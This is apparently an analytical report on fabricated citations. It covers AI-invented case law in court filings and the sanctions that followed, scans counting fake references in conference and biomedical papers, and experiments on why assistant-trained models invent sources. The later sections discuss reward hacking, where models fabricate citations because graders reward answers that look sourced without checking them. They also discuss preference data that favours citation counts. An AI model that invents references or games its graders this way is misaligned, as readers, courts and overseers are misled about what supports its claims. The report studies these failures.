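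Removing a false citation doesn't always fix the problem. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law that those cases had supposedly supported. According to Vaquill (2026), a legal-data company, the judge wrote that this was not a correction and called it a cover-up. A claim that cited an invented source needs a real source or should be removed. An editor who deletes only the fake references from an AI-written report makes the same mistake, and readers lose a sign that the claims may be unsupported.

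### Certificates of checking

Under Rule 11 of the US federal rules, anyone who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments rest on existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Feldman and the lawyers in *Mata* signed their filings under this rule. In effect, every signed brief with fabricated cases in the federal trial courts has included this certification.

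Some courts have responded to invented cases by requiring more specific certifications. Florida changed its rules so that, from 15 June 2026, every signer certifies having verified any AI-generated content, Mondaq reports. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes the requirement that the cited authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Mondaq counts 797 court orders on AI in filings, some of which only require lawyers to disclose that they used it. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring a certificate throughout its region but decided against it. The Ninth Circuit, in *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), required one for two years from a single firm that it had sanctioned.

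Requiring a certificate that citations were checked is itself a format check. The court clerk can see whether the certificate is there and signed, but not whether anyone opened a case. A chatbot can write the certificate as easily as it writes the citations. A rubric that awards points for stating "all sources verified" has the same weakness.

*Jimenez-Fogarty* suggests that such statements can be unreliable. Gorenstein ordered the lawyer to explain how she had drafted two briefs that cited numerous non-existent cases. She replied in a sworn statement that she follows a "diligent process" and manually compares case names, docket numbers and page references with the original sources. Gorenstein found that she could not have done this for the two briefs, since a manual check of any of the fabricated citations would have exposed it at once. He fined her $2,500. Her statement described the right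 procedure, but Gorenstein complained that it offered only "airy generalities" and never explained where the invented cases came from. She wrote it after the errors were known, so she had far more reason to be careful than someone ticking a box on an ordinary filing.

Some filings have reached court without being reviewed by the lawyer responsible for them. In *LiveVideo*, another New York case, filings carried the typed signature of a lawyer who had neither written nor reviewed them and had let others use his login. One still contained the AI tool's line "Here's a revised and more coherent version of the text". The judge awarded the other side $85,056, according to the National Law Review. Illinois Lawyer Now's *Seventh Circuit Sanctions Attorney for Filing Brief with AI Hallucinations* (2026) describes an immigration appeal in which about half the cited cases were invented or wrongly labelled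 as Seventh Circuit decisions. The lawyer admitted that he had not reviewed the brief, and said that another lawyer, who was not on record in the case, had used AI for it.

Rulings on fabricated citations filed with one of the newer AI certificates are harder to find, partly because rules like Florida's are recent. Rule 11 suggests that these certificates will do little to detect errors but will settle who is responsible for them. When a Delaware judge ruled on a filing with invented authorities in November 2026, the local lawyer said that he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors anyway. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge found that all three lawyers had broken the rules of conduct but fined only the other two.

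A certificate would be more useful if it included evidence that others could check. The lawyer might have to list who read each case and when, or attach the decisions from a named database. Someone would still have to check the attachments, since the copies could be invented, as they were in *Mata*. Goldberg Segalla's policy was closer to a certificate without such evidence. The firm had once required leadership to approve any use of AI in briefs, but by the time of the Chicago filing it only required lawyers to "meticulously review" the output.

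### What the penalties respond to

Courts seem to punish lawyers more for how they respond when a citation is questioned than for the citation itself. Cushing wrote that the most serious misconduct in the Chicago case came after the lawyers had time to find and disclose all the errors. The Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026) and said she would probably have received a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming. In *Dec v. Mullin*, the judges limited the penalty to a public rebuke because the lawyer was contrite and the false cases supported an undisputed point.

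A court may find a clear violation and impose no penalty. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn't An Excuse* (2026) discusses *Mercante v. Tarzia*, in which a lawyer admitted using AI to find cases and citing them in a filing without checking them. One of the cases didn't exist. In October 2026, Judge Margo Brodie held that he had violated Rule 11 but declined to sanction him. Another judge had already warned him against doing it again, and the rule limits sanctions to what is enough to deter a repeat.

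This makes sense for courts, which need lawyers to admit mistakes quickly, but it makes the size of a penalty a poor measure of how bad the citations were. The penalties may also be weak deterrents. Vaquill found dollar figures above $1 in 158 US decisions involving lawyers, with a median of $3,000. At the $575 an hour that MacMull charged, $3,000 covers about five hours of work, while reading 60 cases for ten minutes each takes ten hours. If only money were at stake, a lawyer who thinks getting caught is unlikely could save money by not reading the cases. Suspension, public embarrassment and losing a client's case matter far more, but they are rarer or harder to quantify.

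### Counting the cases

Charlotin's database is the usual source for the size of the problem. It had about 1,600 entries from 35 countries in June 2026, according to The Straits Times, and 1,870 on 11 August. Vaquill found 2,184 on 12 October, 1,492 of them from the United States. The total grew by about 300 in those last two months, or roughly five a day.

Vaquill also downloaded the data and counted the US entries by type. It sells legal data, partly to people who want to verify citations, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. But its counts are specific, and it states their limits openly.

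| US entries, 12 October 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| People representing themselves | 885 |
| Involving a lawyer | 587 |
| Lawyer entries from 2023 | 4 |
| Lawyer entries from 2024 | 14 |
| Lawyer entries from 2025 | 207 |
| Lawyer entries from 2026 so far | 361 |
| Lawyer entries with a professional sanction | 116 |

About 59% of the US entries involve people representing themselves, who may have no access to Westlaw or Lexis and may not know that a chatbot can invent a case. Plausible briefs have become easier to write, which has probably helped many of these people, but a database of errors would not show that benefit.

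Of the 587 entries involving a lawyer, 466 list the tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified", so the entries give little evidence about which tools are to blame. ChatGPT is named most often, but 30 to 40 entries name a product sold to lawyers. ChatGPT also has the most users, so its lead doesn't show that it is more prone to inventing cases than its rivals.

The barrister Matthew Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* listed 100 suspected and confirmed cases in late October, up from 76 eight weeks earlier in his *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*. His total includes suspected cases, so it isn't directly comparable with the 59 UK entries in Charlotin's database in June.

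These numbers don't show how often court filings contain invented citations. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on invented material, plus some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It doesn't try to cover the "necessarily wider" range of fake citations in court papers. It leaves out false citations that neither side nor the judge notices, and those that a lawyer withdraws before the judge writes about them. In a New York bankruptcy case in April 2026, opponents told a party about its invented cases, and the party itself reported them to the court. If most errors ended like that, the database would be very incomplete.

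The number of filings that people write with AI is also unknown. If, for illustration, US lawyers had filed 50,000 AI-assisted documents by mid-October 2026, the 361 lawyer entries for the year would be 0.7% of them. If they had filed a million, the share would be under 0.04%. Nobody knows which is closer, and both percentages would leave out any errors that no court noticed.

Growth is hard to interpret for the same reason. Several changes could explain why the number of lawyer entries rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025. More lawyers began using AI, and opponents learned to look for invented cases, which they now have some financial reason to do. Judges may also have become more willing to write about the problem instead of dealing with it informally. Better models would tend to lower the count. The database can't separate these effects, so each AI-assisted brief could be less likely to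 contain invented cases than it was two years ago, even though the total has risen. But lawyers did not stop filing invented cases after *Mata* made the danger famous.

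## How did invented references get past reviewers in science, consulting and government?

Invented references get past reviewers mainly because reviewers rarely look references up. A journal article has only a few reviewers, often volunteers, who have a lot else to judge and gain nothing by checking its bibliography, whereas the opposing side in a court case gains from exposing a false citation. Scans of papers published in 2025 found at least one invented reference in about 0.2% of biomedical papers and in 3.7% of papers at one AI conference, and every scan that compares years shows a rise.

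### Scans of conference papers

The sharpest rise appeared at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three conferences on how computers process human language. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) extracted 741,656 references from the 17,842 papers these conferences published in 2024 and 2025. A program picked out references that mentioned one of the conferences or arXiv, an online archive where researchers post papers before or without peer review, and searched for their titles in four databases. The team searched by hand for titles that had no close match. They counted a reference as fabricated if they found no such paper, or if the nearest one differed in at least two key details, such as the authors and the venue.

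The program flagged 2,950 papers, and 295 of them contained a fabricated reference, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. EMNLP 2025, the last of the six meetings, had 154 of the 295, and 105 of those were in the main programme or its companion volume. The 154 made up 3.7% of the meeting's papers, up from 0.4% a year earlier. The true number of papers with fabricated references is probably higher, because the search left out references that mentioned neither arXiv nor one of the conferences.

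GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Its tool flagged references it could not find online, and its staff checked each one. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026), which is based on the company's published list, reports that they confirmed 100 fabricated references in 53 papers. Three to five reviewers had read each paper. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* gives 51 papers and notes that GPTZero was using the analysis to promote its new citation checker. This commercial interest is a reason for some caution, but the list is public, so anyone can look up the 100 references.

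Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for reference lists and also ran their reference-checking program over 56,381 papers from eight AI and security conferences. The program flagged 2,530 of 2.2 million references, and people confirmed that 739 of the flagged references, in 604 papers, were invalid. The share of papers with an invalid reference averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and reached 1.61% in 2025. Much of the 0.89% probably has causes other than AI, because ChatGPT came out only in late 2022.

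The numbers are smaller in research on how to teach computing. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) found 3 fabricated references in the 2025 proceedings of the SIGCSE Technical Symposium and 17 in the 2026 proceedings, spread across seven papers. With counts this low, one careless author can change the totals substantially, and a single paper at another conference contained seven fabricated references. The search was also narrow. Almost 74,000 references in the field did not match a record in the publisher's library, and the team followed up only the 904 that seemed to cite a computing-education venue.

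### Scans of the biomedical literature

The biggest count of individually identified fabricated references comes from a May 2026 letter in *The Lancet* by a team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. The team checked 2.5 million papers from the open-access part of PubMed Central, published between January 2023 and February 2026. For each reference with an identifier, a program compared the details in the paper with the record under that identifier. It put the mismatches through several filters and searched for them in four databases, including Google Scholar. The team counted a reference as fabricated if none of the databases listed its title.

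Of 97.1 million references, 4,046 in 2,810 papers failed this test. About one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers, which is worrying because doctors and writers of clinical guidelines rely on reviews. The team estimated that 91% of the references it flagged were fabricated, but did not estimate how many it missed. Practical Neurology notes that the team excluded every reference without a PubMed identifier.

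That exclusion probably matters a great deal, because an invented reference has no PubMed number of its own and could enter the count only if it carried another paper's number. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, avoided this restriction by searching by title for 111 million references from arXiv, PubMed Central, the biology archive bioRxiv and the social-science archive SSRN. Some real works always fail to match, so the team took the failure rate before chatbots as a baseline and counted only the excess. In August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN.

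For PubMed Central, this amounts to about 8,140 fabricated references in August 2025 alone, twice what the *Lancet* audit found in more than three years. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues is better evidence of how many fake references there are than the *Lancet* audit, which is better evidence that particular references are fake. Their estimate of 146,932 for 2025 across the four collections assumes that the baseline did not change. If the databases had fallen behind on the newest literature, some real papers would be counted as invented.

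| Papers scanned | Earlier share with an invented reference | Latest share |
|---|---|---|
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP | 0.28% (2024) | 2.59% (2025) |
| Eight AI and security conferences | 0.89% (2020–2024 average) | 1.61% (2025) |
| NeurIPS | Not scanned | 1.1% (2025) |
| SIGCSE Technical Symposium | 3 papers (2025) | 7 papers, or 2.3% (2026) |
| Open-access biomedical papers | 0.04% (2023) | 0.36% (early 2026) |

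The table seems to show that medical researchers are far more careful than AI researchers, but much of the gap probably comes from the *Lancet* audit's stricter test. When Zhao and colleagues applied one method to both, arXiv's rate per reference was only about 1.4 times that of PubMed Central. (arXiv also holds a lot of mathematics and physics, where they found lower rates than in computer science.)

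### One bad reference among forty

Most affected papers have only one or two invented references (49 of the 53 NeurIPS papers and 2,564 of the 2,810 biomedical ones), which makes them hard to catch by sampling. If a paper has 40 references, one of them invented, and three reviewers each look up five at random, each reviewer has a 12.5% chance of picking the invented one. The chance that at least one of them does is about 33%.

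A spot check is much more likely to catch a heavily contaminated paper. In a 2025 paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references that the *Lancet* audit verified were fabricated. Anyone who looked up five of them at random would have had a better than 99% chance of finding at least one fake. Very likely, either no reviewer or editor did this, or someone did and let the paper through anyway.

Xu and colleagues received 94 usable survey replies from researchers, and 76.7% of the reviewers among them said they don't check references thoroughly. Among authors, 41.5% admitted to pasting in ready-made reference entries without checking them. It is hard to blame the reviewers too much, because checking is slow. The same team needed 16 people and about a month to check its 2,530 flagged references by hand, or roughly eight per person per working day. Flagged references are harder to check than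 most, which take about a minute each, but a reviewer with several papers of 40 references each would still need hours to do tedious work that nobody has asked for.

### What was invented and what was borrowed

Ansari sorted the 100 NeurIPS references by their most obvious fault, working alone from GPTZero's notes.

| Type | Number | What was invented | What was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | 66 | Authors, title, page numbers | Often the journal or conference |
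| Partial corruption | 27 | Some of the authors, title or venue | The rest |
| Hijacked identifier | 4 | Authors and title | An arXiv number or similar, belonging to another paper |
| Placeholder | 2 | Nothing yet, because the template was never filled in | Little or nothing |
| Plausible title | 1 | Title | Probably the author |

Partial corruption covers quite different errors. One reference names nine engineers who did publish together in 2020 but gives the wrong title, volume and pages, so a reader would struggle to find their paper. Another gives the correct title of a real paper on testing step-by-step reasoning in models, but omits two of its authors, lists someone who didn't write it and names the wrong conference. A search for the title finds the paper in seconds, so Naboulsi's rule would count this reference as an ordinary error.

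Ansari argues that these references got through because busy reviewers use quick tests, and each kind of mixture passes at least one. A reviewer may check whether the title fits the field, and most of the invented ones do. A reviewer may also recognise an author, since real names often appear on papers those people never wrote, or click the link. By Ansari's coding, the identifier in 33 of the 100 references led to a real but different paper, so a reviewer who clicked would notice the error only by comparing that paper's title with the reference.

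This probably describes how a reviewer who glances at the list would be fooled, but it doesn't explain how two of the 100 references got through as unfilled templates. One credits its paper to "Firstname Lastname and Others" and adds that the address is still to be updated. The simpler explanation is that the reviewers did not read the list, or never saw that version of it. The scans cover final papers, which authors can edit after acceptance, and Sakai and colleagues complain that it's often unclear what changed between review and publication.

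Ansari also reports, as a critical finding, that all 100 references combined several types of deception. The procedure almost guaranteed this result, because it gave each reference both a primary and a secondary type. The proportion of each type also depends on the search method. Denny and colleagues looked specifically for real titles with the wrong authors, and of the 30 fabricated references they found, 17 were of this kind and 13 were wholly invented. GPTZero's tool instead started from references it could not find.

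### Did AI write them?

The evidence that AI is the main cause of the overall rise is strong. The rate of unmatched references was steady until late 2022 in all four collections that Zhao and colleagues studied, and rose fastest from mid-2024. Papers whose wording showed more signs of AI writing also had more unmatched references. The *Lancet* letter suggests that publication delays of 100 to 200 days fit the timing in medicine, but its team could not determine the cause. The letter mentions two other possible causes, which are changes in the journals the archive covers and paper mills (businesses that sell manuscripts).

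Attributing any single reference to AI is a guess. GPTZero calls a reference a "vibe citation" if it "likely resulted from the use of generative AI", a definition quoted in The Indian Express' *How AI hallucinations, fake citations are creeping into scientific research* (2026). In practice, the company excludes mistakes a person might plausibly make and attributes the rest to AI.

People can copy an invented reference without using AI themselves. Sakai and colleagues found that a nonexistent paper on attacks against language models has its own Google Scholar entry and is cited by other papers. Readers could not tell an author who copied that entry from one who trusted a chatbot. Ansari traced one of the NeurIPS references to an early version of an arXiv paper by other researchers, who later removed the reference. Ansari suggests that a model had learned it in training, but an author could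 equally have copied it from the earlier paper. Zhao and colleagues found that such phantom entries in Google Scholar have multiplied since 2024, so a search there may seem to confirm a paper that does not exist.

### What the scans can't see

All these scans look for works that don't exist or whose details are badly wrong, so they miss a real paper cited for a claim it doesn't support. Zhao and colleagues describe such citations as harder to detect than invented ones and more common, as the audits of deep-research agents also found.

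They also found that in papers containing an invented reference, the valid references lean more towards prominent, highly cited authors than the reference lists of similar papers do. The invented references lean the same way. That suggests a model recommended many of the real ones too, and an author who never looked for the fake paper may not have read the real ones either. The evidence is indirect, because papers with invented references come disproportionately from authors with few earlier publications, who may simply cite famous people more.

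People misused sources before chatbots existed. Denny and colleagues mention a 2021 study in their field which found that authors did not always report the conclusions of cited papers accurately. So the scans measure a new and fairly small problem that adds to an older one, whose size they can't estimate.

### Reports for clients and governments

Two of the best-known cases outside academic publishing date from 2025. According to Ansari, Deloitte Australia refunded 98,000 Australian dollars after fabricated citations were found in a report it had written for the government. The US government's "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health also contained fabricated citations, which were discovered only after publication. Zhao and colleagues cite a news report in *Science* that officials played down the errors.

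In both cases, the people responsible for the report had already released it. A consulting firm checks its own work before delivery, and a client who pays for expertise may see little need to repeat the research. Once a report is published, outsiders who know the literature can check it, and some may find their own names on papers they never wrote. Many consulting reports stay private, so nobody outside the client's office can check them, and the few public cases are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

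Unlike a journal's readers, a consulting firm's client can ask for its money back. This gives the firm a direct reason to check its references, but a refund doesn't help anyone who has already relied on the report.

Experienced editors make these mistakes too. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* mentions an editorial co-written by the editors of a higher education journal. At least nine of its 31 references cited nonexistent articles or gave the wrong journal or authors.

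### Bans, rejections and retractions

The penalties on paper are now severe. According to Aaron Tay, who heads data services at the library of Singapore Management University, arXiv bans authors for one year if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what a language model wrote. Such evidence includes hallucinated references and leftover remarks by the chatbot. After the ban, arXiv will take their papers only once a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. The rule doesn't forbid using AI. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced it on X and explained it in an interview with *Nature*.

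NeurIPS and ICLR, another large AI conference, treat hallucinated citations as grounds for rejecting a paper or withdrawing its acceptance. According to Denny and colleagues, some computing-education venues reject such papers without review, the Association for Computing Machinery may retract them, and one journal bars authors from resubmitting the work. Tay describes a machine-learning book that Springer Nature retracted because the publisher could not verify 25 of the 46 references.

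Such action is still rare. When the *Lancet* team finished its audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the 2,810 affected papers (all but about 45), according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026). Many publishers may not have known, because the audit was the first to identify a lot of these references, so the figure reflects poor detection more than leniency.

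Some evidence suggests that the older safeguards stopped only a minority of fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, the rate of fabricated references in these manuscripts was about 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. The moderators were not checking bibliographies, so they were probably rejecting papers that were poor in other ways. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of the fabricated references got through moderation. Of the fabricated references in bioRxiv preprints that later appeared in a journal, 85.3% were still there in the published version.

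No one knows yet whether the new penalties work. Zhao and colleagues' arXiv data end in August 2025, before the ban, and the *Lancet* audit ends in February 2026. The ban could plausibly have a large effect, because a year without arXiv is a serious penalty in fields where researchers read preprints first, and checking that 40 papers exist takes about an hour. But authors will weigh that penalty against the chance of being caught, which has so far been low.

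Sakai and colleagues oppose punishing authors for a few bad references, because the errors may come from a contaminated database and because the conferences accepted these papers for their substance. They would rather give authors a program to run before submission so they can correct what it finds. Ansari and the *Lancet* team also want automated checks before review. For invented references, such checks seem more promising than penalties alone, since they don't rely on volunteers to catch the errors. Neither checks nor penalties do much about citations to real papers that don't support the claim. An author can usually say they misread the paper, so such a citation falls well short of the "incontrovertible evidence" that arXiv requires.

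## Why do models supply citations they cannot back?

Models invent references partly because they don't know real ones, but the strongest evidence suggests that being asked for sources also contributes. In a November 2026 study, models trained as assistants gave answers with invented references about twice as often when the prompt asked for sources, although the request didn't change what they knew. Most versions without assistant training did not react this way. It's still unclear whether assistant training rewards answers that look sourced or just teaches models to follow instructions. The study covers only fabricated citations. Non-supporting citations probably have a further cause, because a model can settle on a sentence before picking a source for it.

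### Four explanations

The most familiar explanation is that a model can't recall the details of most papers, so it fills the gaps with plausible names and titles. If that is the only cause, fabrication should depend on how obscure the work is, and the wording of the request shouldn't matter much.

Another explanation is that models are rewarded for guessing. According to Naboulsi's summary, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that standard training and evaluation give more credit for a confident guess than for admitting uncertainty. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining, so it should always guess. If the test deducted k points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the average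 score only when the chance p of being right satisfied p − k(1 − p) > 0, or p > k/(1 + k). With k = 3, the model should guess only when it is more than 75% sure.

A guessed year of birth is sometimes right, but a made-up combination of title, authors and journal almost never matches a real paper. A grader who looked up the reference would give it almost no credit, so inventing one raises a model's score mainly when nobody checks it.

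One explanation is that models learn to fabricate citations as a form of reward hacking, because graders in training prefer answers that look sourced and don't open the sources.

The last explanation is that assistant training teaches a model to do what the user asks, including when the user asks for two citations. The model may invent the papers only because it can't meet the request any other way, even if its training never rewarded citations in particular.

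| Explanation | Fabrication should rise when | Fabrication should fall when |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The work is obscure or too recent | The model knows more or can search |
| Guessing pays | Graders give no credit for "I don't know" | Wrong answers cost more than abstaining |
| Reward for looking sourced | Graders count citations without opening them | Graders check the sources |
| Compliance | The user demands sources | The user accepts fewer sources, or none |

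These explanations can all be true at once. Missing knowledge is probably part of almost every case, because a model that could recall two suitable papers would not need to invent any. The other three explanations try to account for why a model that lacks a reference writes one anyway.

### The same model, asked four ways

Naboulsi tested these ideas with 900 questions, 100 for each combination of three subjects (US federal case law, scientific papers and medical studies) and three levels of difficulty. "Known-real" questions asked for well-known works. "Obscure-but-real" questions asked for works that had been cited only 2 to 49 times. "Unanswerable" questions asked for works that don't exist, and were included only if a search of four databases found no similar title.

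The questions went to 12 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training. They came from three series of open models: Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, Tülu 3 with 70 billion, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. Each series included the base model and three later checkpoints. The first followed supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The second followed preference training, in which it learns from pairs of answers where one is marked as better. The third was the finished assistant. None of the models could search.

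Each checkpoint answered every question four times, with a different instruction after the question:

- no instruction at all
- a request for at least two academic citations with authors, year, title and venue
- a request for a thorough answer of at least three substantial paragraphs, with no mention of sources
- a statement that uncertainty is better than a wrong citation

That produced 43,200 answers. An answer counted as fabricated if it had at least one fabricated citation, and an answer without citations counted as clean. Naboulsi published the hypotheses and analysis plan before running any model, and the paper lists 14 later changes to the plan.

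Asking for two citations raised the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation from 34.2% with no instruction to 73.7% in the nine post-trained checkpoints, but lowered it from 9.0% to 0.8% in the three base models. The difference between the two changes was 47.8 percentage points, and it was above 40 points in each of the three subjects.

The request for citations might have raised fabrication just by making the models write longer answers, which have room for more references. Under the third instruction, which tests this, 45.5% of the post-trained checkpoints' answers contained fabricated citations, about 11 points more than with no instruction and 28 points fewer than with the request for citations. Length therefore explains less than half of the rise.

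The gap between the citation request and the length request depends on how carefully someone checks the references. Under the original plan, a citation counted as real if an automatic database search had matched it. Many of those matches were wrong, so Naboulsi had a model judge re-examine them, which widened the gap from 12.6 points to 28. The direction is the same either way, but both figures rely on a judge that sometimes calls real works fabricated, so the differences between prompts are more trustworthy than the rates themselves.

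In contrast to the main finding, a pilot study on Claude Haiku, a commercial model, found that asking for a longer answer raised the odds of fabrication about sixfold, while asking for citations raised them less than threefold. Naboulsi treats this as exploratory because it involved one small model, but it's the study's only result from a commercial assistant, so the main finding may not carry over to the products most people use.

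### Why base models cite so little

The fall from 9.0% to 0.8% reflects how rarely base models cite sources, rather than greater care. They produced a citation in 5% to 21% of their answers, while the finished assistants did so in 76% to 84%. A base model continues a text, and a likely continuation of an instruction can be another instruction. Naboulsi notes that the base models often repeated the prompt and mostly stopped citing when asked to cite. Few of their answers could therefore contain a bad citation.

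The fall also didn't hold up when he added three more checkpoints, including the 72-billion-parameter base version of Qwen2.5, which is from a fourth series and behaved like an assistant. The table shows the unadjusted share of answers with a fabricated citation.

| Base model | No instruction | Asked for two citations |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.0% | 0.2% |
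| Qwen2.5 72B | 47.8% | 71.7% |

Across all 15 checkpoints, the estimate for base models barely changed with the request (11.9% to 10.1%), while the estimate for post-trained models again rose steeply, from 35.2% to 74.9%. The rise in post-trained models is therefore the solid finding. Naboulsi doesn't know why Qwen2.5 behaves differently. Its pretraining text may already have contained many examples of instructions and answers. If so, the exception fits the compliance explanation quite well, because a base model that had learned to follow instructions would also invent references when asked for them.

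The effect of the instruction about uncertainty supports the same explanation. Adding one sentence that said uncertainty was preferable cut the share of answers with any citation from 67.7% to 31.9%, averaged over the 12 checkpoints, although it helped some checkpoints much more than others. Naboulsi compares this with a 2026 study of science problems by Ren and colleagues, in which newer and stronger models could reach correct answers by invalid shortcuts. In that study, prompts that discouraged shortcuts and allowed the models to give up raised the abstention rate from 0% to 27.3%.

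Much of the increase in fabrication when models are asked for citations comes from their giving more references. If each reference has a 40% chance of being invented, an answer with one reference has a 40% chance of containing a fake, and an answer with two has a 64% chance. Naboulsi used a measure that flags an answer if it contains even one fake. Across 15 checkpoints, the request for citations multiplied the odds of fabrication 6.75 times as much in post-trained models as in base models. After he adjusted for the number of citations, that figure fell to 2.28.

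The adjustment can't cleanly separate the two effects, because the request itself changes how many references a model writes. In the test by Xu and colleagues, asking for at least two references probably added pressure to invent them, since the question usually concerned a single work.

### The prediction that failed

The reward explanation led Naboulsi to predict that fabrication would rise with each stage of training, most of all on the obscure-but-real questions, where he thought the incentive to fabricate was strongest. Before the experiment, he set out what would count as success.

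On the obscure-but-real questions, the estimated share of answers with an invented reference rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the finished assistants. It rose about as much on the known-real questions, so the predicted difference did not appear.

With only 12 checkpoints, that result was weak evidence. Naboulsi had planned 23 but ran 12 because of the cost of computing, and he found after the analysis that he had never recorded the change. With 12, the experiment had a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size he had predicted, below his 80% minimum. Three extra checkpoints raised the chance to 83%. The effect was still absent, and the estimate had turned slightly negative, meaning fabrication rose a little less on obscure works than on famous ones. He had fixed the rule for adding checkpoints before collecting them, so he couldn't stop when the result suited him. Under the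 strictest threshold in his plan, though, the chance of detection was only 69%.

It's unclear how much this failure should count against the reward explanation. A grader who prefers answers with citations and never checks the citations would do so on easy and hard questions alike. Training on such a grader's scores could well produce a general habit of citing, which is roughly what the results show. Naboulsi also mentions this possibility but gives it no weight as evidence. The contrast between obscure and unanswerable questions has a similar weakness. A model that has never come across a paper can't tell whether it is obscure or doesn't exist, so there's little reason to expect it to treat the two kinds of question differently.

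The failed prediction limits how much missing knowledge can explain. The study estimated that, for scientific papers, the odds of a base model inventing a reference were about 6.7 times as high on unanswerable questions as on known-real ones. For the finished assistants, the ratio was only about 2.3. Difficulty still mattered, but much less, because the assistants had become much more likely to invent references even when a famous paper would have sufficed.

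The timing within training fits the reward explanation less well. Compared with the base models, the odds of fabrication were 10 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 17 times as high after preference training, and still 17 times as high in the finished assistants. On a logarithmic scale, about four-fifths of the rise had happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, when the models had only imitated example answers and no grader had scored their own. Rewards may still have played an indirect part, since the example answers might come from people or models that cite heavily because readers like it. But the simplest explanation is that the models learned from examples that a good answer includes references, without learning to check whether the references exist.

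### What the activations contain

Asking a model to be careful would do little good if it had no internal trace of whether a reference was real. Naboulsi looked for such a trace with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). He probed the finished 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on 4,587 citations from its own answers, of which 2,363 were fabricated and 2,224 were real.

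He measured each probe by its AUROC, which here is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen fabricated citation above a randomly chosen real one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe he had trained on general true and false statements scored 0.947 on statements of that kind but 0.434 on the citations, which is no better than guessing. A probe trained directly on citations scored 0.886 on citations from questions it had not seen.

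The second result doesn't seem to come from the probe detecting hard questions, since a probe trained to estimate question difficulty scored only 0.522 at picking out fabricated citations. But the successful probe could be detecting unfamiliar references rather than false ones. A reference that the model has seen hundreds of times probably produces different activations from one it is making up. The difference hardly matters to a reader, since either signal could serve as a warning sign.

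This makes it less plausible that the model cannot distinguish the cases at all. It doesn't mean that the model knows a reference is fake and cites it anyway, a reading Naboulsi explicitly rules out. He also tested only one small model, using a compressed copy of its weights so that it would fit on his own computer. He had planned to run the main version of the test on a 70-billion-parameter model but ran out of money.

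### What graders prefer when they don't check

The reward explanation requires a grader that prefers answers containing fabricated citations. To test whether a careless grader would, Naboulsi built a small preference model that used only four features of an answer: the number of citations, whether they were well formed, and whether the author names and venues looked plausible. He trained it on Tülu 3 answers and tested it on pairs of OLMo 2 answers, one from the base model and one from the finished assistant. It preferred the assistant's answer 86% of the time.

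Almost all of that came from the number of citations. When the two answers had the same number, the preference for the assistant's answer dropped to 52%, counting ties as half. Of the 904 such pairs, 856 were ties, so the other three features rarely affected the result. The preference model did not favor references that looked more scholarly.

The demonstration is limited because it used no preferences from human or commercial graders. The preference model seems to have learned only to tell post-trained answers from base ones. The OLMo 2 base model averaged 0.09 citations per answer and the finished assistant 1.31, so counting citations was bound to distinguish the two. The demonstration shows that a grader who counts citations would favour the models that fabricate more, but not whether real graders behave this way.

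Studies suggest that many people favor answers with citations, even when the sources don't support them. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) collected more than 24,000 conversations in which users saw answers from two AI search systems side by side. Users tended to prefer the answer with more citations, even when the cited pages didn't support its claims. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding and colleagues (2025) showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random and unrelated to the answer. Trust fell among people who checked the citations.

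People who won't open the links can reasonably prefer answers with more citations. An answer with sources is usually better than one without, and a user comparing two chatbots for fun has little reason to spend ten minutes checking each citation. But companies use such comparisons to train models and to decide which version to release. If the training data reflects a preference for more citations, a model can satisfy it by adding citations of any quality.

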